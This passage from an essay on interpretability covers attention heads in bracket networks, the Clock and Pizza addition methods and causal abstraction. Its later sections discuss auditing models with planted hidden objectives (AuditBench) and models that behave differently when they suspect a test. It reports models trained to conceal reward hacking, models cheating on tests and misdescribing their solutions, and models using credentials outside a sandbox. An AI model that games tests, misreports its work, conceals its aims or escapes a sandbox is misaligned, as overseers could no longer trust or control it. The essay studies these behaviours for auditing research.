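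Li and colleagues avoid that mistake by saying openly that the heads they use may not cause the behaviour, but another objection from Joshi and colleagues does apply to them. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would pass the same test and fail elsewhere. For safety-critical uses, they say, people have to ask when a method will stop working. Knowing that barometers respond to air pressure lets a person foresee the trouble with the hill, which a long record of readings and storms alone would not.

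In the bracket networks, the number of layers was one shared cause of hierarchical heads and the nesting rule, because a single layer was apparently too few for either. It can't be the only link, because the heads still had predictive value among networks with the same number of layers and weight decay. In those networks, the random starting parameters or the order of the examples may have led to both.

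The sign-matching heads work against the behaviour they are used to predict. Tablets for high blood pressure are similar, because people who take them tend to have higher blood pressure than people who don't, although the tablets lower it.

### What would settle the matter

Ablation shows what a finished network relies on, but a head might also have helped the network to learn the rule and become unnecessary later. Researchers could test this by intervening during training, for example by penalising any head that separates positions by depth. If such heads help networks to learn the nesting rule, fewer networks should learn it under the penalty, whereas about as many should learn it as before if the heads are only a sign that a network will do so.

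Researchers could also train networks to report the greatest depth in each string as well as to accept or reject it. Many of these networks would presumably develop heads that track depth, whatever rule they used to accept or reject strings. If the heads then no longer predicted the nesting rule, the original correlation would have depended on the original training. Li and colleagues changed the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay, but they always trained the networks on the same task and examples, so their results provide little evidence about whether the correlation would survive a change in the task.

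A third approach is to compare causal and non-causal signs directly and see which still work in unfamiliar conditions. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) did this for a different question, whether a language model would answer a particular input correctly. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two others. To find the part of the model's internal state that carried a step of the solution, the researchers copied part of the state from one run into another and checked whether the answer changed as expected. They then altered irrelevant details, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and tried to predict when the model would go wrong. Across five tasks, the best causal method improved the average ranking score by about 14 per cent over earlier methods.

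The advantage was less consistent in a follow-up on computer code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two language models judge whether their own programs were correct, and tried to predict when those judgements were right. They fitted their predictors on one programming language and tested them on another. For Qwen3-Coder, the ranking score of an ordinary predictor based on the model's internal state fell from 0.76 to 0.67, while that of a predictor restricted to the part that controlled the judgement fell only to 0.73 from the same starting score. Predictors restricted to randomly chosen parts of the same size did much worse, so the advantage did not come merely from using less information. But for gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best non-causal one, and no method worked reliably when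 the type of programming task changed.

Campos and colleagues also found the reverse of the bracket result. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the located part from one run to another produced the intended judgement more than 90 per cent of the time. Although this part determined the model's answer, it was no better than a random part at predicting whether the answer was correct in a new programming language.

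So a sign can predict a model's behaviour without causing it, or cause the behaviour and still predict it poorly. The follow-up gives some support for using causes as predictors, since the causal predictor lasted better in one of the two models, but it doesn't justify ignoring other signs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures on unfamiliar data as a significant challenge for work on models' internals.

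An auditor of a bracket network has an easier option. Once a hierarchical head has led her to think of the nesting rule, she can write a few dozen strings like `())(()` and see what the network does with them. She then doesn't need to know whether the head causes the network's behaviour or only indicates it. The distinction matters when she cannot create the unfamiliar situation herself, because then she has no other way to tell whether the head still predicts the behaviour.

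## A network that adds numbers: testing an explanation of the internals

The attention heads in the bracket networks were clues to which rule a network followed, but they did not show how the network applied it. Researchers have worked out nearly the whole calculation in another small network, so they could test their explanation step by step.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. This is addition modulo 113. It works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, but with 113 hours instead of 12.

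The researchers trained the network, a single-layer transformer, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these sums but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to get nearly all the other sums right too.

### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle on a circle, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. An ordinary clock, with 30 degrees to each hour, is enough to show how it then adds 9 and 5. The number 9 becomes 270 degrees, which has a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. The number 5 becomes 150 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The network combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

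cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is 2 on the clock.

The network scores every number by the cosine of the angle between it and the total, then outputs the number with the highest score. In this example, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

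On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network avoids such narrow margins by using five circles with the numbers in different orders. On one circle, each number is 14/113 of a full turn from the next, so numbers that differ by 8 are almost in the same place, and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. But on another circle, where each step is 35/113 of a turn, that answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from all five circles, and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

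### Removing and replacing parts

The circles could have been a by-product of learning, as some of the heads in the bracket networks may have been. Nanda and colleagues therefore removed parts of the network and measured its loss, a penalty that is close to zero when the network is confident and right. Before they removed anything, the loss was about 0.00000024.

If the explanation is correct, the last step needs only ten quantities, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles. When the researchers removed these ten and left everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 from guessing evenly across all 113 answers. When they kept the ten and removed everything else that fed into the last step, the loss fell to half that of the intact network, presumably because what they removed was noise or left over from memorising.

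Removing a part can show that it matters, but not that it does what the explanation says, so the researchers also replaced parts with the formulas meant to describe them. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula based on a single circle. Replacing the activity of all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent and did not affect accuracy. The other 79 neurons fitted less well, so the explanation is a very good but incomplete approximation.

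Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to look back at the network's training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network hardly improved on sums it had not seen, and an observer who tested only its answers would have concluded that it was still just memorising. But over the same period, its performance on the sums it had seen depended more and more on the five circles, which showed that it was already learning to add. The researchers had to study the finished network to know which circles to look for, and had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

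### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks have learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating model adds using repeating patterns and trigonometric identities. But networks that add correctly may not all do it this way.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the method just described, which they call the Clock. In the other, they fixed the attention to weight every position equally. That network also put the numbers on circles and added perfectly, but it used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

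The Pizza method uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is halfway from the centre to 7, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is 1. On the clock, both pairs add up to 2, and both midpoints are on the line through 1 and 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line, and every other sum has its own line. The network can therefore find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. The areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

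This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, which is on every line, so it gives no information about the sum. On a circle of 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite because 59 is odd, but some pairs are close to opposite, and the right answer then gets a weaker score. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to a single circle, it got only 33 per cent of sums right and failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles, it got 91 per cent right. The Clock network got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers.

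Someone who mistook the Pizza network for a Clock would pass any observational or changed-input test on its answers. She would fail an internal-intervention test in which she had to predict which sums the network would get wrong with only one circle left. She could discover her mistake without examining the network's internals if she could see its scores as well as its answers, because in a Pizza network the right answer's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

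A rough check might not have shown her that the Clock explanation was wrong. On single circles, the Clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores. That could look like success to anyone who had not tried the Pizza formula, which accounted for 99 per cent. Networks can also use other methods, and only about a third of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clean circles.

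### Swapping values

Many researchers now test explanations of this kind against a standard called causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out its formal theory. Under this standard, a simple algorithm explains a network if people can match the algorithm's internal values to parts of the network so that changing a value in the algorithm affects its output in the same way as changing the matching part affects the network's output. Researchers usually make these changes by swapping, which means copying an internal value from one run into another.

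Suppose a network adds three numbers on a 12-hour clock. Someone proposes that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the subtotal, and that a certain group of neurons holds the subtotal. She tests this with the inputs (9, 5, 4) and (1, 3, 7). The algorithm computes a subtotal of 2 and an answer of 6 for the first input, and a subtotal of 4 and an answer of 11 for the second. If she copies the second subtotal into the first run, the algorithm calculates 4 + 4 and gives 8.

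She then does the same with the network. She runs it on 1, 3, 7 and records the activity of the chosen neurons. Next she runs it on 9, 5, 4, but replaces those neurons' activity with what she recorded. If the network outputs 8, the swap supports her explanation. If it still outputs 6, the neurons make no difference to this sum. If it outputs 11, they probably hold the final answer, not the subtotal.

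An algorithm that adds the last two numbers first would give the same answers to every ordinary sum. But copying its subtotal from the second input into the first would give 9 + 10, which is 7 on the clock. Swaps can therefore distinguish between procedures that give the same answers to every ordinary sum. Researchers repeat the swaps for many pairs of inputs and report the proportion of swaps in which the algorithm and the network give the same output, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes.

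### The case for a causal standard

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this kind of test central to the field. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations of neural networks that are "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". The explanations should be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, describe how causes produce its behaviour, and be refutable by evidence.

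They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's too. "Income minus debt" was behaviourally faithful to scorer C but not explanatorily faithful, because scorer C also added income and debt.

Like de Regt and Dieks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use an oracle to separate prediction from explanation. People who treat a model as a black box can trust it only because of its record or what they know about its training. These can be good reasons to trust the model, but they don't explain why its answers are right.

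Budding and Zednik (2024) argue on more practical grounds, in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, that good explanations should both predict behaviour and support interventions. A bank should not trust a credit scorer if it can't predict that the scorer will treat women and men equally. A car manufacturer should not trust a vision system if it doesn't know how to intervene when the system fails to detect cyclists.

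In their view, most existing methods do only one of these. A surrogate model such as a decision tree can imitate a system's outputs without showing which parts an engineer should change. Other methods can identify neurons that respond to, say, pointy ears, but don't show how those neurons work with the rest of the network to produce the answer "cat". Budding and Zednik recommend something like psychologists' cognitive models, which have to fit both a person's behaviour and what is known about the brain. They consider mechanistic interpretability and causal abstraction promising early examples.

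The explanation of the addition network meets both demands, because it gives the right answers and correctly implies what will happen when researchers remove or replace parts. But the second demand matters more to the car manufacturer, whose engineers have to repair the system, than to the bank, which can test for equal treatment by changing the applicant's sex on many forms.

### Too many explanations

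Causal tests are less useful if very different explanations can pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", meaning it output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1.

Several algorithms can compute this from simpler steps. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either is true.

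The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then tried to identify the logical step each neuron in a circuit carried out, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

One neuron can have two interpretations that both fit its activity perfectly. Suppose its activity is 0 when neither input is 1, 1 when one of them is, and 2 when both are. If we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is on when at least one input is 1. If we set the threshold at 1.5, it is on only when both are.

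Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to match their steps to the network's neurons. They found 159 ways that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm, so the swaps still did not settle which algorithm the network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has only one ideal explanation. Even if they are right, passing these tests does not show that an explanation is the ideal one.

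However, the counts make the disagreement look larger than it is, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they locate the same algorithm. If a building has two staircases to the roof, two people can each describe a different one as a way up without contradicting each other. They would conflict only if someone claimed that everybody uses a particular staircase.

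Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that people do not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. This seems right when two explanations predict the same result for every intervention anyone might make, because no decision could then depend on which is correct. If their predictions differ for some intervention, researchers should try it and see which explanation fails. The danger is that the predictions match for every intervention researchers have tried but differ for one that an engineer will make next year.

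Tiny networks give little indication of how common this problem is in large ones. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But the number fell as networks learned more tasks at once, up to four, and large language models learn many more than that. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) therefore measured the problem in language models from three families, by testing every subset of the neurons that researchers would normally report as responsible for an answer. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. An auditor therefore has more reason to doubt a single circuit explanation of a borderline decision than of a clear one.

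### When the matching does the work

The neurons holding the subtotal were easy to identify in the addition example, but in real networks a value is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use a mathematical function to translate the network's activity into a new set of variables. They swap one of these variables, translate the result back into activity, and let the network continue.

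In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without limits on this translation, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The proof's main assumptions are that each layer retains all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some state that could produce it. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable in practice.

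The problem arises because a sufficiently complicated translation can compute the algorithm's output itself. It can identify the input from the network's activity, determine what the algorithm would output after the swap, and put the network in a state that produces the same output. Similarly, a pupil who knew no arithmetic would get full marks on a test if an interpreter corrected every wrong answer before passing it to the teacher.

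Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and chooses the one who isn't giving. With a complicated translation, this algorithm passed every swap in untrained models with random parameters, which could not do the task. The theorem does not cover such models, because it applies only to networks that perform the task.

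However, when the researchers fitted the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it mostly failed. Auditors can therefore require an explanation to pass swap tests on kinds of input that nobody used to find it. They can also repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the explanation does as well there, its score is no evidence of what the trained network has learned.

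Researchers can also restrict the translation. Most use linear functions, which can only rescale the neurons' activities and add them together. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, scores with linear translations rose as the model learned the task, as one would hope. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no large pretrained language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, so a linear test could miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results but admit that they can't formally justify doing so.

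Linear translations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some can link causally unconnected features, which together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More restricted translations avoided some false discoveries but failed on tasks that needed more flexibility.

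Other work studies when the matching can be trusted. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under matched interventions doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version of causal abstraction assigns each variable its own separate part of the network. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing method can find a correct causal abstraction without a candidate algorithm, but only in systems where many small parts do similar jobs.

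Nanda and colleagues' explanation is less vulnerable to these objections than a high swap score would be. They specified sines and cosines on five circles, rather than fitting a flexible translation until the network agreed with an algorithm. The network still added correctly when they replaced most of its neurons with those formulas. Even a skilful interpreter could not have produced that result with an untrained network.

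### Calculating without foreseeing

Anyone who can add can predict the network's answers without the explanation, so a test of whether people can understand the explanation has to use consequences they could not work out from arithmetic alone.

Suppose an engineer has all of Nanda and colleagues' formulas but cannot picture what they describe. She can use a computer to calculate correctly what will happen when a circle is removed. She has the causal grasp that Woodward's account requires, because she can answer a wide range of questions about interventions. But she can't recognise the consequences without exact calculation, so she does not meet de Regt and Dieks's criterion.

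Her colleague pictures the circles and can see that removing one will shrink the right answer's lead, because every circle has some wrong answers almost next to the right one and the other circles are needed to rule them out. If the network uses the Pizza method, he can also see that sums of nearly opposite numbers will go wrong first. He needs a computer to work out how many sums will fail, just as the physicist needed a calculation to work out how far the pressure would rise.

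Both have the same causal explanation, but only he meets the criterion. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so the formulas may still be intelligible to her in some other way. If they are not, de Regt's second criterion implies that she does not understand the network's behaviour, no matter how many correct answers she calculates.

That seems too harsh if she only has to answer a question that someone else has chosen, such as whether the network will still work without a certain circle. Her calculation answers that question, and a mental picture would add nothing. But she is at a disadvantage when she has to decide what to ask. Her colleague would think of testing nearly opposite numbers, while she might have to try every pair. That is feasible for 12,769 sums, but not for all the texts that people could give a language model.

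Budding and Zednik do not require cognitive models to be interpretable, although they think it helps. They would accept a model that researchers could only run on a computer, provided it reproduced the system's behaviour and supported interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

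The addition network supports the conjecture, since a school pupil could follow its method. But finding that method took a great deal of work by hand, and Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks. A correct causal explanation of such a model might be so long that nobody could see what followed from it without running it. Auditors could still use it to look up the effect of a particular change, but it would help them little more than the model itself in deciding where to look for faults.

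## A language model with a planted aim: what auditors had to find

Auditors usually have no list of a language model's true faults to compare with their findings. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim, trained it to conceal that aim, and had four teams investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the aim.

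### The aim and the habits

The aim was a form of reward hacking. Developers often train a language model by having another program score its replies, and the model learns to write replies that score well. Reward hacking means getting high scores in ways the developers did not want. For example, if the scoring program overrates long replies and lists, a model that exploits this will pad its answers and turn simple advice into bullet points.

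Ruth might notice these habits after reading a few thousand conversations, and could then predict roughly what most replies would look like. Omar might suggest that the model has learned what scoring programs favour and writes that. Both would expect long replies and lists. But if the model had also learned that scoring programs favour quotations, Omar would expect quotations too, even in kinds of conversation Ruth had never read. He could test his idea by showing the model a document describing a new preference of the scoring program and checking whether its replies change to match.

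The teams in the 2025 audit had to identify the aim, so a list of habits like Ruth's would presumably not have been enough. This standard is closer to the causal accounts than to the predictive one, because the aim is supposed to explain why the model has the habits. But a team could meet the standard without knowing anything about the network's internals. Two techniques from that audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues later reused, need only text. In one, investigators have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, they have it continue plain text outside a conversation. A model that has learned to conceal something when it answers users may still reveal it when it writes in another role.

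In another audit from 2025, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, exchanging text with models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed in tests. Audits by people are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't look for it again. The result from four teams is therefore weak evidence about which techniques work best.

### Fifty-six models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing techniques on many models. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, invent citations about AI safety, or get more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

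The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which evaluators had observed it. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used a milder method, which trained the models on conversations with the admissions edited out, and a stricter one, which also penalised the original admissions. Combining the two ways of planting with the two ways of training against admissions gave four models for each behaviour, or 56 in all.

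The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model under investigation, and it usually had one extra tool. At the end it made 10 guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged at least one of them correct. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Successful investigations |
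|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three text techniques: writing the start of the model's reply, having it write the user's message, or having it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| One of the same three techniques, with a second model supplying many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Replies from the model after a change to its internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

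The best tools used only text. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had milder training against making admissions. For these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. The same tools made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stricter training.

To succeed in AuditBench, an investigator had to name the model's behaviour. For the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, a complete answer includes who gets the flattery. An investigator who knows this can predict that the model will praise an Anthropic researcher's weak draft, and that the praise would stop if the researcher said she worked elsewhere. The investigator would therefore pass an observational test and a changed-input test. The investigator need not know which part of the network responds to the word "Anthropic",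 or whether the model learned the behaviour from documents or from conversations, and so could still fail any internal-intervention test.

AuditBench's allowance of ten guesses is generous, though, because an investigator can list the right one without knowing which to believe. She could find out by testing each guess, for example by sending the same draft twice, once as an Anthropic researcher and once as a researcher at another company. AuditBench did not require such tests, so its success rates measure how often an investigator had the right idea, even if she lacked grounds for believing it.

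### Correct clues and wrong conclusions

Several tools produced good evidence, but the investigator failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The first problem is that the investigator never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The second model fixed this by supplying varied prompts automatically.

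A tool can also draw attention away from better evidence. The ready-made test conversations came from Petri, an automated auditing program whose standard scenarios mostly give a model chances to commit high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those without them, and half of them used questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. The summaries helped with some behaviours. Investigators who had them identified the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But they identified the models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 without the summaries.

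The change meant to increase honesty was worse, because it often made models report faults they did not have. The investigators then followed these false leads.

Investigators may have a correct and relevant clue and still not think of the right explanation. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features people can label, found a feature related to the format of inputs and outputs in programming competitions. This was close to the planted behaviour, but the investigators followed it up with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, summaries plainly described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigators mistook this for flattery.

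The people who priced flats in New York had a similar difficulty. De Regt holds that how much a theory helps depends on its user's skills, and the same is true of tools. The three text techniques could already reveal the planted behaviours, but they helped this investigator only after someone had made them easier to use. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator might need less help.

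They also checked the tools separately by telling a language model the planted behaviour and asking whether a tool's output was evidence for it. This is much easier than thinking of the behaviour in the first place. Developers who demonstrate an explanation method on a fault they already know about have the same advantage, so their demonstration may exaggerate how much the method would help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

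But correct clues sometimes led to the right answer. One set of models is sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For the easiest of these models, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it compared the answers with the model's views on other kinds of regulation. The features suggested what to ask about, and the answers to ordinary questions then showed which explanation was right, as new strings could for the bracket networks.

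### Planted and natural faults

These success rates may overstate how well auditors would find real faults. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Julian Minder and colleagues, compares a model's internal activity before and after training on a narrow subject. The difference reveals the subject even when measured on the first few words of unrelated text, and a language model that examined such differences could reliably identify what the training had been for. A fault that emerged gradually from broad training might leave no such obvious trace.

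Success also depends on how the researchers planted the fault. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent for models that had learned the fault from documents and had the milder training against admitting it, but only 22.2 per cent for models that had learned it from conversations and had the stricter training. For this second group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about 2 percentage points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports the same dependence as its main finding about tools that examine a model's internals. (A "model organism" is a model given a fault so that researchers can study it.) *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that researchers check how natural a model's internal activity is before they draw conclusions from it.

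Planted faults can be harder to find than accidental ones when the model is also trained to hide them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models hard to resist confessing, whereas a model with an accidental fault may not have learned to conceal it. Some planted faults still showed up in ordinary replies, and investigators reliably noticed flattery and self-promotion just by talking to the model.

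The exercise also differs from an audit of a released model because investigators got credit only for finding planted faults. Llama had faults of its own before anyone planted any, so an investigator could find a real one and get no credit. An auditor of a released model would want to know about every serious fault, but she has no list to check her findings against, so after finding one fault she still doesn't know whether to stop looking.

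It is hard to say which of these effects is larger. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models with many kinds of training, since nobody knows which kind best resembles a future fault. That seems wise, but someone deliberately trained each of the 56 models to have a particular fault, and testing more models of this kind would not show how much the deliberate training matters.

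### Does the model behave well because it suspects a test?

Developers often publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran before releasing a model. In several of its cards, Anthropic has examined whether its Claude models behave well partly because they recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If so, the models may behave worse in ordinary use than in tests.

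Omar's method is difficult to apply here because no single entry indicates whether a language model is being tested. The model has to infer this from details such as an implausible company or a convenient chance to misbehave. An experimenter can remove the details she notices, but the model may respond to others. The alternative is to change the model's internals so that it is less likely to treat the same text as a test.

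Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports such an experiment, with results for both honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) and longer automated audits. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes what the researchers did. They first found that the model's representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content", meaning the patterns of internal activity that go with those concepts, had grown stronger during training. These patterns were active when the model read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail. The researchers then suppressed them while the model was running, a technique called activation steering. The model voiced far less suspicion of being tested and in some cases misbehaved more often.

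This is evidence that some of the good behaviour depended on those representations. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour depended on suspicion of a test, because a model might also use a representation of fake content for other purposes, such as recognising a fraudulent invoice. Suppressing it could then make the model more willing to help with fraud even if suspicion of a test had no effect on its behaviour. Woodward's conditions for an intervention exclude changes that affect the outcome by a second route like this. Suppressing unrelated representations by the same amount is a useful comparison, but it can only rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect.

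The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thinks that evaluation awareness was not the main reason for the model's better results. He points out that its behaviour also improved in some tests where it had too little context to tell a test from real use. His argument relies on cases where the clues to a test happened to be missing, so it doesn't require changing the model's internals. However, someone still has to judge whether the clues were missing for the model as well as for a human reader.

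Anthropic (2026) examined evaluation awareness again in its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppressing representations related to this awareness led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became more willing to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it and to help users with misuse, but other results hardly changed.

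Anthropic gave two readings of this. The model might help with misuse more often in real use than it did in tests. Or considering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use and the test results would hold. Mowshowitz says it should not be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the same representations are active in real conversations where users attempted misuse, and whether suppressing them there makes the model more cooperative.

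He also reports that steering reduced the model's voiced suspicion but seemed to have much less effect on its unvoiced suspicion. A small change in behaviour could therefore mean that suspicion has little effect on behaviour, or that most of the suspicion was still there.

### The newest models

The problem has grown since then. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

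To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But it also said it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, but acknowledged that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

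The card also includes a measure of the model's internal suspicion that it is being tested, which cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internals to review each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

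cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, either in direction or in size. The complaint seems fair. A score of 6 already implies a causal claim, that awareness shaped a choice, but the judge infers it from readings that go together with the choice. Whether the model would have chosen differently without the awareness is a what-if question, and the 43 per cent doesn't answer it. Even if every one of these judgements were right, they could include choices that awareness made worse.

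In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment from outside the company, using a honeypot in which models are tempted to cheat. Some attempts began with an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts without the line and 7 per cent with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

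This is a changed-input test, and its result means that anyone who relies on openly labelled tests will underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats, at least in situations like this one. peralice calls the work very tentative, as it took a couple of days and the main comparison used one environment. The line might also work as a hint to behave well, whatever the model had already inferred about being tested. The 34 per cent cannot be taken as the rate in real use, because the model may have suspected a test even without the line.

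peralice also found that the model's descriptions of its own solutions could mislead. Some transcripts looked so honest that the automatic grader seemed to have made a mistake in marking them as cheating. On closer inspection, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

### Withholding, repairing and trusting a model

An auditor who can predict a model's misbehaviour can recommend withholding the model without knowing the cause, because she only needs to show that the misbehaviour occurs. If she shows that a model flatters one company's researchers or favours one country's interests, the developer has a reason to hold it back, and finding the neurons responsible doesn't strengthen her case.

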